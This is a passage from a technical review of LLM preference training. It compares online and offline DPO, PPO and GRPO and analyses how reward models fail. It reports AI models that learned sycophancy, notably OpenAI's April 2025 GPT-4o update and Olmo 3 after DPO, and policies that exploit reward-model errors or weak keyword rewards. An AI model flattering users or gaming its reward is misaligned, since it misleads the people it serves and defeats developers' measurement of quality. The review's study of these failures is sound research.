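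Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations. The first was that online training covers a wider variety of answers. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. In the original order, this would have reproduced the online run exactly. In random order, the result was little better than with the original fixed data, except on conversations from Chatbot Arena. The policy apparently needed to see the right answers at the right point in its training. The order didn't have to be exact, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm. (This test concerns which answers the data contains. It does not refute Song and colleagues' coverage theory, which concerns answers that the trained policy might drift towards.)

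Another possible explanation was that the fixed answers were too poor. To test this, the researchers used the finished online policy, which wrote much better answers, to generate both answers in each pair of a new fixed dataset. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model.

The third explanation was that a separate preference model picks the better of two answers more accurately than a policy does. This was true, and Swamy and colleagues found the same. Preference models reached 70 to 90% accuracy on their training data, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. But offline policies that picked more accurately did not write better answers. The online policies wrote the best answers, yet they picked the better answer in the fixed pairs less than half the time.

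The researchers then replaced IPO with plain supervised fine-tuning on the better answer of each pair, to check whether training on contrasts was the problem. Online training still did better, again except on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, however, the shuffled online answers worked about as well as fresh ones, so the variety of answers may matter more here than it did with IPO.

Finally, they increased the policy from 770 million parameters to 3 billion and 11 billion. Online training's lead shrank only slowly. On two of the three datasets in this test, training on the shuffled online answers came much closer to matching training on fresh ones as the policy grew. The case against the first explanation is therefore weakest for large models, the kind frontier laboratories train.

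Including at least one answer from the SFT model in each pair did improve the fixed data. Such pairs worked better than pairs in which both answers came from later online policies, even when those two policies differed greatly in quality. A fixed dataset therefore helped most when it resembled the first stage of online training.

### Distance from the starting model

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied how fresh the answers used in PPO were. The group included four of the researchers who had introduced DPO. Each PPO update used 64 answers, but the policy generated between 64 and 256 answers before the first update. With 256, the last updates used answers from an outdated version of the policy.

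The researchers rewarded answers for their length, so they knew the true reward. When the goal was to write as little as possible, which the starting model rarely did, PPO learned faster and reached shorter answers with fresher data. Freshness made almost no difference when the goal was to match the average length in the training data. In another test, most of the preference data consisted of very short answers that the starting model seldom wrote, and fresh answers gave PPO a larger advantage in the reward model's scores. Fresh sampling therefore helped most when the policy had to move far from its starting point.

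Fresher answers also gave higher rewards with two algorithms simpler than PPO when Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on general instructions.

The PPO algorithm itself had one advantage, which was that it could make eight updates on each answer and do about as well as with one. Supervised training on the best sampled answers improved with a second update but got worse with many more. The researchers credit PPO's clipping, which lets it reuse answers that take a lot of compute to generate.

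The study also compared offline DPO, which lowers the probability of bad answers, with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, which does not. DPO did better when good answers were unlikely under the starting model, and also on two general instruction datasets. When good answers were already likely, the two methods did about equally well.

Finally, the researchers combined this push away from bad answers with fresh sampling. The policy generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on pairs made from the ranking. This on-policy DPO beat both offline DPO and PPO on the two length tasks that required a large change. These tasks were simple, and the researchers caution that on-policy DPO won't always beat PPO. But the result shows that a developer can get the benefit of fresh answers without PPO.

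### DPO with refreshed answers

By then, several groups had started retraining DPO models in rounds on new answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that early work on this iterated DPO got much stronger results than ordinary offline DPO. They also describe a 2024 study by Xu, Li and colleagues in which DPO with periodic refreshes could beat fully online DPO if the reference model was updated more often. That study covered only tasks without checkable answers and used several sets of added weights to stabilise training.

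The early record was not uniformly good, as Xu, Fu and colleagues' programming tests had shown.

Lanchantin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, made a more systematic comparison. They started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often they copied the policy's latest weights to the model that generated the answers. In offline DPO, they never updated this generator, so the starting model wrote all the training answers. In online DPO, they updated it after every training step, and in what they call semi-online DPO, every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also trained the model with online GRPO.

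For mathematics, the researchers used competition-style problems with known answers. For DPO, they randomly picked a correct answer as the chosen one and an incorrect answer as the rejected one. They skipped problems whose answers were all right or all wrong, so the policy never had to imitate a solution from elsewhere. GRPO learned from eight answers per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on three tests.

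| Training | Generator refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, offline DPO achieved a little over half of the improvement from online DPO. Updating the generator to match the policy every 100 steps was enough to gain the rest. At 64 examples per step, the policy could train on up to 6,400 pairs between updates. The differences between online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO were small, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points on Math500 and about 5 on AMC23. These errors cover variation from repeated sampling of the finished models, but not variation between training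 runs.

For open-ended requests, the researchers took 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and the researchers used the best and worst for DPO training. Refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable, and one pass through the prompts took only about 32 steps, so they tested intervals of 5 and 10. GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o judged the results on length-controlled AlpacaEval and on ArenaHard.

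| Training | Generator refreshed | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4-1106 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
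| GRPO | Every step | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(The paper prints two of these column headings the wrong way round. The table above follows the scores that the paper repeats elsewhere.)

Fresh answers mattered more here than in mathematics. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 30.8 points and offline DPO raised it by 7.4. Online DPO also scored higher than GRPO in three of the four columns. Frequent refreshes made more difference on ArenaHard with GPT-4o as the judge, where refreshing the answers every 10 steps gave a score of 43.0 and online DPO gave 50.4.

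This is good evidence that DPO's disadvantage comes mainly from stale answers, because the same loss did about as well as GRPO once the answers were fresh. In the mathematics runs, though, online and semi-online DPO also updated the reference model, while offline DPO kept the original one. This difference can't explain the whole effect, because the reference model stayed fixed in every chat run and the gap there was larger.

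The GRPO in these experiments used neither a value model nor clipping, so the results show that online DPO can match a basic form of reinforcement learning, but not whether it can match full PPO. The results also come from a single starting model.

Fully online DPO had its own problems. In mathematics, when the reference model was not updated, answers sometimes shrank until performance fell. In the chat runs, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. DPO training also sometimes diverged suddenly, a problem the researchers reduced by changing an optimiser setting. Adding a supervised term on the chosen answer, as Meta had done for Llama 3, did not help, probably because the chosen answers were not losing much probability without it.

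The choice of tasks had a larger effect than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on math and chat together gave 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge, close to or above the scores from training on each alone.

Semi-online training could also save time, since the generator can produce many answers in parallel while the policy trains. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to matter most for large models and for agents with long tasks, but they report no measured speed-up.

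### Learning from two weak models

Fixed answers can still be useful. DPO on answers from two smaller models improved Tülu 3's arithmetic, although imitating the better of those answers had lowered its score to 70.3%. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which reports this test among many others, proposes that a model can learn more from the difference in quality between two answers than from either answer alone.

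The researchers' simplest test counted bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. When the researchers reversed the preference, the number fell to 1.1, and when both answers in each pair had three headings, it hardly changed. DPO shifted the model in the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, but it could badly overshoot the examples.

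A mathematical example explains why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Suppose the student classifies points correctly 70% of the time, one teacher 60% and the other 53%. If each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, the cosines of their angles with the true direction are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Subtracting the weaker teacher's direction from the better teacher's leaves a component of 0.2 towards the truth. Training can improve the student if

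$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N,$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the three cosines for the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors. Here the left side is 0.128, so $N$ must be below about 0.21. In many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular and $N$ is usually close to zero. The student must also stop training before it learns too many of the teachers' errors. Geng and colleagues prove this for a simple classifier, and a language model need not behave the same way.

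For a full-scale test, they replaced Tülu 3's preference data with pairs in which the preferred answer came from a small model and the rejected answer came from the next smaller model in its family. This made grading by GPT-4o unnecessary, which had cost about $10,000. The table shows the results of DPO on the same SFT model. The average covers 11 benchmarks.

| Preference pairs | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MATH | Average |
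|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 81.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | 84.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

The best pairs from the weak models worked as well as the original data. On MATH, the gain could have come from learning from a stronger model, since Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1, about twice as much as the model in training. The arithmetic results are more convincing evidence that a weaker model's answers can help. Qwen 2.5 1.5B solves only 66.2% of the GSM8K problems, yet its answers helped raise another model's score from 76.0% to 79.8%.

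The researchers then paired Qwen models of seven sizes in all 21 combinations. Results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 on a 1-to-5 scale scored by GPT-4o, and then levelled off. Two combinations, in which the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, made the trained model worse. Both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely during this training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the model to avoid rejected answers that were far better than its own.

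Later results with a smaller model were weaker. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests of five pairs of answer-writing models with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Changes in average score ranged from -1.02% to +1.64%, and even the best pair lowered scores on two of the seven benchmarks. A difference in quality within a pair therefore does not guarantee a useful dataset.

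### Delta learning in Olmo 3

Ai2 faced a related problem with Olmo 3 Think, which no longer improved with further supervised fine-tuning on answers from the available models. Ettinger and colleagues made those answers useful again by training with DPO, pairing them with rejected answers that were deliberately even worse to widen the gap in quality.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an Olmo 3 DPO dataset. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. GPT judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more covered multi-turn conversations. Olmo 3's training thus used the contrast between a large and a small model, but the better model did not have to be weak.

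The contrast can also teach unwanted habits. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user regardless of merit, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. DPO on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than DPO on the pairs from the two Qwen models. Larger models differ from smaller ones in more than quality, and a model trained with DPO can learn any consistent difference.

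### Offline training for research agents

Fresh answers are particularly expensive for agents that search the web, because each attempt involves many paid searches. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter agent and spent about $350 on searches for 50 training steps, each of which took 20 to 30 minutes. They argue that offline training makes such agents affordable for academic groups.

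OffSeeker's developers built the agent by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful research attempts by stronger models. The fine-tuned agent then made several attempts at each new task, and a language model graded them. The developers paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave up to four preference pairs per task and about 21,000 in total, and used them for a single round of DPO. The table compares OffSeeker with WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning.

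| Benchmark | OffSeeker before DPO | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every OffSeeker score by 1.0 to 3.9 points, and OffSeeker and WebExplorer each led on three benchmarks. Offline training can therefore produce a competitive small agent. But the two agents learned from different data, and OffSeeker had most of its ability before DPO. The comparison doesn't show what online training would have added to OffSeeker.

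Other results that Zhou and colleagues list suggest that online reinforcement learning could have added much more. It raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-V2 from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH and from 66.0 to 74.1 on GAIA, but changed three scores for the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive by only -0.6, 0.7 and 3.0 points. The benefit of online training varies between agents, and OffSeeker's title, with its phrase that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need", is consistent with both outcomes.

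The claim of zero search costs also applies only to training, because someone had to pay for the searches in the recorded attempts. At the researchers' price of $1 per 1,000 searches and their average of 11.2 tool calls per task, the 33,000 attempts would have cost up to $370, about as much as the 50 steps of GRPO. The attempts behind the preference pairs cost extra. Others still save money by downloading the data, as does a developer who reuses it in many training runs.

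### How the results fit together

With the same loss, training on fresh answers usually worked better than training on fixed ones. With fresh answers, DPO performed about as well as GRPO and, on simple tasks, better than PPO. So most of the advantage that researchers attributed to PPO over offline DPO probably came from sampling. The evidence is less direct for large models, because Tang et al. and Lanchantin et al. trained policies with at most 11 billion parameters.

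The delta learning results are compatible with this conclusion because the experiments compared DPO on weak answers with supervised fine-tuning and with other fixed preference data, not with online training. Offline DPO also improved the model in Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, but less than online DPO did.

The findings about contrast are harder to reconcile. Tang and colleagues gained nothing from widening the gap between two answers, while Geng and colleagues found that a wider gap strongly predicted better results. The level of the answers relative to the student model may explain the difference. Tang and colleagues took both answers from policies that had moved well beyond the starting model. Geng and colleagues saw harm in a similar case, when both answers came from much stronger Qwen models. Their successful pairs usually included a rejected answer that was worth training the student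 to avoid. But the two studies also used different models and losses, so testing this explanation would require changing only the level of the two answers.

The starting model affects how much any fixed contrast can add. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained with DPO, improved by only 0.4 points on average when trained to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model. Tülu 3's SFT model, which had received no preference training, gained between 2.1 and 6.2 points from weak pairs. Tajwar and colleagues' length tests suggest a related limit, since fresh answers added little when the starting model already wrote the desired kind of answer.

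OffSeeker falls between online and offline training. Its training data was fixed, but its own fine-tuned model had generated both attempts in every pair, so the first updates were on-policy. If Lanchantin and colleagues' results carry over to agents, a second or third round of attempts could provide much of the benefit of online training while letting the developer run the searches in large batches.

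## What a separate reward model adds, and how it fails

New answers are useful for training only if something can evaluate them. In most of the online DPO experiments, a reward model or a preference model did this. A DPO-trained policy's implicit reward can also score new answers, although ordinary DPO computes it only for the pairs in its dataset.

### Uses of a separate score

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and can then score any number of new answers. PPO and GRPO train on these scores directly. Developers can also use them to pick the best of several answers, as in best-of-n sampling, or to filter examples for supervised fine-tuning, as Meta did for Llama 3.

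Explicit scores also make it easy to combine goals. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict and a single model might not learn both well. For PPO, Meta used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

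One of Meta's sample answers, which explains how a Ponzi scheme works, scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Under the rule, its reward before rescaling for PPO would be 0.21 if the prompt had a tag and 0.98 if it did not. Meta chose the threshold of 0.15 using a safety test set, where 89% of the answers below it were unsafe and 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. A developer who finds such a rule too strict can change the threshold without collecting new labels. In a DPO dataset, someone has already settled the trade-off by marking one answer in each pair as better.

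A DPO pipeline can get much of this flexibility by using the reward model earlier, to choose the preference pairs, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for chat. The scores then affect the policy only through the choice of pairs, and the DPO loss does not depend on how far apart the two responses' scores were.

### Llama 2's weekly comparisons

Meta's Llama 2 paper is the most detailed public record of how a large laboratory maintained its reward models. Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch contained 5,561 and the last 249,356, as Meta added annotators and they became faster. Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness sets together contained about 166,000.

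Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different versions of the model, and chose one. They also marked how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. In the safety batches, they recorded whether each answer was safe. Meta discarded safety pairs in which only the rejected answer was safe. In 18% of the remaining safety pairs, only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was.

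As Meta's chat model improved, it wrote answers unlike those in the earlier comparisons, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on unfamiliar answers. Meta therefore kept its reward models up to date by collecting comparisons of the latest chat models' answers before each new round of tuning. It also mixed in public preference data, which did no visible harm.

The table shows how often each of Meta's final reward models picked the answer that the annotator had preferred.

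| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness model, safety pairs | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |

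Each reward model did best on its own subject, where it beat GPT-4, which scored 58.1% on the safety pairs and 58.6% on the helpfulness pairs. Many of the pairs were close, and people also agree less often on close pairs, so an average of 63 or 64% is better than it looks next to the 50% that guessing gives. As the chat model improved over the 14 batches, it more often wrote two good answers, and the share of close pairs grew. Average accuracy can therefore fall from one batch to the next even if the reward model has not become worse.

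A separate reward model also let Meta find and fix a specific weakness. Trained with the ordinary pairwise loss, the safety model caught 73.0% of unsafe answers at a threshold of 0.5. Meta raised this to 90.4% by adding a loss term that trained the model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Pairwise accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, so that measure alone would not have shown most of the improvement.

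Meta knew that a chat model trained to maximize a reward model's score might exploit flaws in the reward model. As a check, it scored the chat models with another reward model, trained on public data, and looked for divergence between the two reward models' scores. It found none, and suggested that the regular updates might be the reason. Meta also compared Llama 2 Chat with ChatGPT, using its own reward models and then GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2 Chat's lead was smaller under GPT-4, though its latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

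This process required a steady supply of annotators, which few open developers could afford in 2023. But repeated rounds of comparisons don't require PPO. Meta later combined them with DPO for Llama 3.

### Accuracy on a benchmark and results in training

A team without annotators can download a reward model and use benchmarks to decide which one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a benchmark score predicts the results of using a reward model. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance to the question, and questions with several correct answers. On most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

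Scores on *RewardBench 2* predicted results for best-of-n sampling well. Malik and colleagues had the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, then used each of 113 reward models to pick one. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' *RewardBench 2* scores.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, compared with 60.3 for Tülu 3's DPO model. Among reward models suited to the policy, a very low benchmark score roughly predicted poor results. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO model, and the best PPO policy beat it. Ivison and colleagues had similarly found that a much larger reward model barely raised PPO's average score.

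Some reward models with top benchmark scores did not improve the policy. Their developers had started them from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from Tülu 3's SFT model. Both descend from the same base model, but Meta and Ai2 post-trained them differently. Weakening the KL penalty didn't remove the problem. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts were unlike those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

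The original RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, was an even poorer guide to the top reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among these models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain one way an accurate reward model can fail. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers. Reinforcement learning also needs noticeable gaps between the scores of the answers that the policy is likely to write. They measure these gaps by the reward variance,

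$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

the average squared distance of an answer's reward from the policy's mean reward on that prompt.

Suppose the policy explains the moon's phases correctly half the time and wrongly attributes them to the earth's shadow the other half. One reward model scores the two explanations 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the pair correctly, but the variances of their scores are 0.0001 and 0.16. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power of $-1/3$. This minimum time is almost 12 times as long with the first reward model as with the second. Multiplying all scores by a constant above 1 would raise the variance, so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still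 have low variance on that scale if its scores differ widely only for answers the policy rarely writes.

In their main experiment, the researchers used an existing reward model in place of human judges, so the true reward was known. They trained five reward models on its judgements, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy. They also built another that ranked answers perfectly but compressed the gaps between scores. They then used each reward model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, a policy gradient method that, like GRPO, needs no value model.

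| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate but compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward. Across all the runs, the correlation with the gain in true reward after one pass was 0.83 for variance and -0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlation depends partly on the artificial reward model, and Razin and colleagues warn that the relationship varies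 between sets of reward models.

The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training continued. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. Training with a more accurate reward model also usually reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting model.

The best reward model also depended on the policy being trained. The theory predicts this, because reward variance depends on which answers the policy writes. It also fits the failures that Malik and colleagues saw with reward models built from a different post-trained model, though they did not measure whether low variance was the cause. Training the reward model on the policy's own answers raised both its reward variance and its accuracy on those answers. A laboratory that keeps labeling new output from its latest model, as Meta did, therefore has an advantage that a downloaded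 reward model can't provide. An open developer in 2023 would have had to build that process to get the full benefit of PPO.

### Implicit and explicit rewards

A developer could score new answers without a separate reward model if a DPO policy's implicit reward were as good. *RewardBench* (2024) made it possible to compare the two by placing both on one leaderboard. Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues found separate reward models more accurate in their experiments.

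Lin, Seto and colleagues compared a separate reward model with DPO's implicit one in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), training both on the same preferences. The implicit reward model fitted the training data about as well, but across five tests with shifted prompts or answers, its accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at most. An average loss of that size wouldn't rule out using a DPO model as a judge, but answers keep shifting during online training, and the implicit reward model was weakest on shifted data.

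*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to how each reward scores an answer. An explicit reward model computes its score from a hidden vector that summarises the whole text. Two answers with the same meaning tend to have similar vectors, so training on one also affects the score of the other. The implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of the tokens in the answer. Training on "the sun lights half of the moon" raises the probability of those tokens but may do little for a paraphrase. In the researchers' tests, implicit rewards relied more on such surface features and did worse when the wording changed.

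The same paper gives evidence against the theory that implicit rewards are worse because writing is harder than judging. In a route-finding problem on a network, a model learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones by its implicit reward, even though it could not produce valid routes itself. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of reward may have a simpler cause than Swamy and colleagues proposed, although their experiments still show that online training helped less when judging was no longer easier than writing.

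### Too much optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of a policy exploiting errors in its reward model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimized a policy against these proxies using PPO or best-of-n sampling. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

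They found that simple formulas described the gold reward well. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ as constants fitted separately for each method, the gold reward was

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constant $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ the damage from optimizing too far. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.1, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold reward of 2.5 when $d$ is 5, and the gain falls to zero when $d$ is 10. Larger proxy models and more comparisons delayed the decline. In these experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping PPO early and did not improve the gold reward at the same distance from the starting model.

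DPO can be overoptimised even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, IPO and a third offline loss. They trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, varied the strength of the constraint, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then dropped, often before the first pass through the data was complete. Formulas like those of Gao and colleagues fitted these curves too.

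The mechanism must be different in offline DPO, because the policy gets no scores for new answers during training and so can't search for ones that the judge overrates. A likely cause is the drift towards answers outside the dataset that Song and colleagues' theory describes. A developer using PPO can plot the reward model's score against an independent judge's to see whether they diverge. With offline DPO, the developer has to sample answers and evaluate them separately to see any decline.

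### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) shows that OpenAI was still updating its main chat model with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, using several reward signals with different weights. It does not name the reinforcement learning algorithm.

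The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

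OpenAI released the update because its offline evaluations looked good and, in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests included no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. If people approve more of a model that agrees with them, a model trained on approval will also do well in a test of approval. This failure goes beyond the one Gao and colleagues studied, in which a reward model copies its judges badly, because here the judges' immediate reactions were themselves a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted.

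Replacing reinforcement learning with DPO would not have solved this, because pairs built from the same ratings would contain the same preference for agreement. DPO also made Olmo 3 more sycophantic even without user ratings. Separate reward signals let OpenAI trace the problem to a particular mix of signals and change it, but the ease of adding another signal had also helped cause the problem.

### Checks, rubrics and model judges

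Developers have responded to these weaknesses partly by relying less on a single learned score. Some researchers have tried to extend the checks used for mathematics and code to open-ended writing. For the key-word part of their reward, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini list the key points in a good reference answer and pick out key words for each. During training, a program measures what fraction of those key words appears in the policy's answer in the same order. If the key words for a point are "sun", "half" and "angle", and the answer has only "sun" and "angle", the score for that point is two thirds.

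Jiang and colleagues also trained base models, and compared more kinds of reward on them than on the instruction-tuned models. The table gives averages over their five open-ended benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B base | Qwen2.5 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| SFT on 10,000 answers | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| SFT on 100,000 answers | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
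| GRPO with overlap of word sequences (BLEU) | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| GRPO with a model judge and a checklist | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| GRPO with key words and checks of length and format | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The reward model and the model judge did about equally well, and both did worse than plain supervised fine-tuning on ten times as much data. The key-word reward did best and added less than 1% overhead compared with training on random rewards. But it is still only a rough measure of quality, because an answer that denies that the sun lights half of the moon also contains the right words. A policy could therefore learn to exploit this reward too.

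A rubric gives a model judge more specific instructions. It lists criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, each with a positive or negative weight $w_j$, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. In the version used by HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j},$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for the moon question gives 5 points for mentioning that the sun lights half of the moon, 3 for mentioning the viewing angle, and -4 for blaming the earth's shadow. An answer that mentions the lit half but also blames the shadow earns $(5-4)/8$, or 0.125. A developer can see exactly why it scored badly, which a single number from a reward model does not reveal.

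Writing good rubrics by hand is expensive. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another, the judge, to compare two answers using that rubric. Both models received a reward when the comparison matched a recorded preference. They were trained in turns, starting with the judge, because training both at once would have kept changing what each had to learn. The researchers report an average gain of 4.7% on reward-model benchmarks.

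The resulting judge can serve either DPO or reinforcement learning. For DPO, the policy writes two answers, and the pair enters the data only if the same answer wins in both orders of presentation. For reinforcement learning, the judge compares each sampled answer, in both orders, with the answer the policy writes by always taking the most likely token. The sampled answer earns half a point for each win. Xu and colleagues report that both uses improved the policy. Rubrics therefore give a developer no particular reason to leave DPO, even though the frontier recipes of 2026 mostly use them as rewards.

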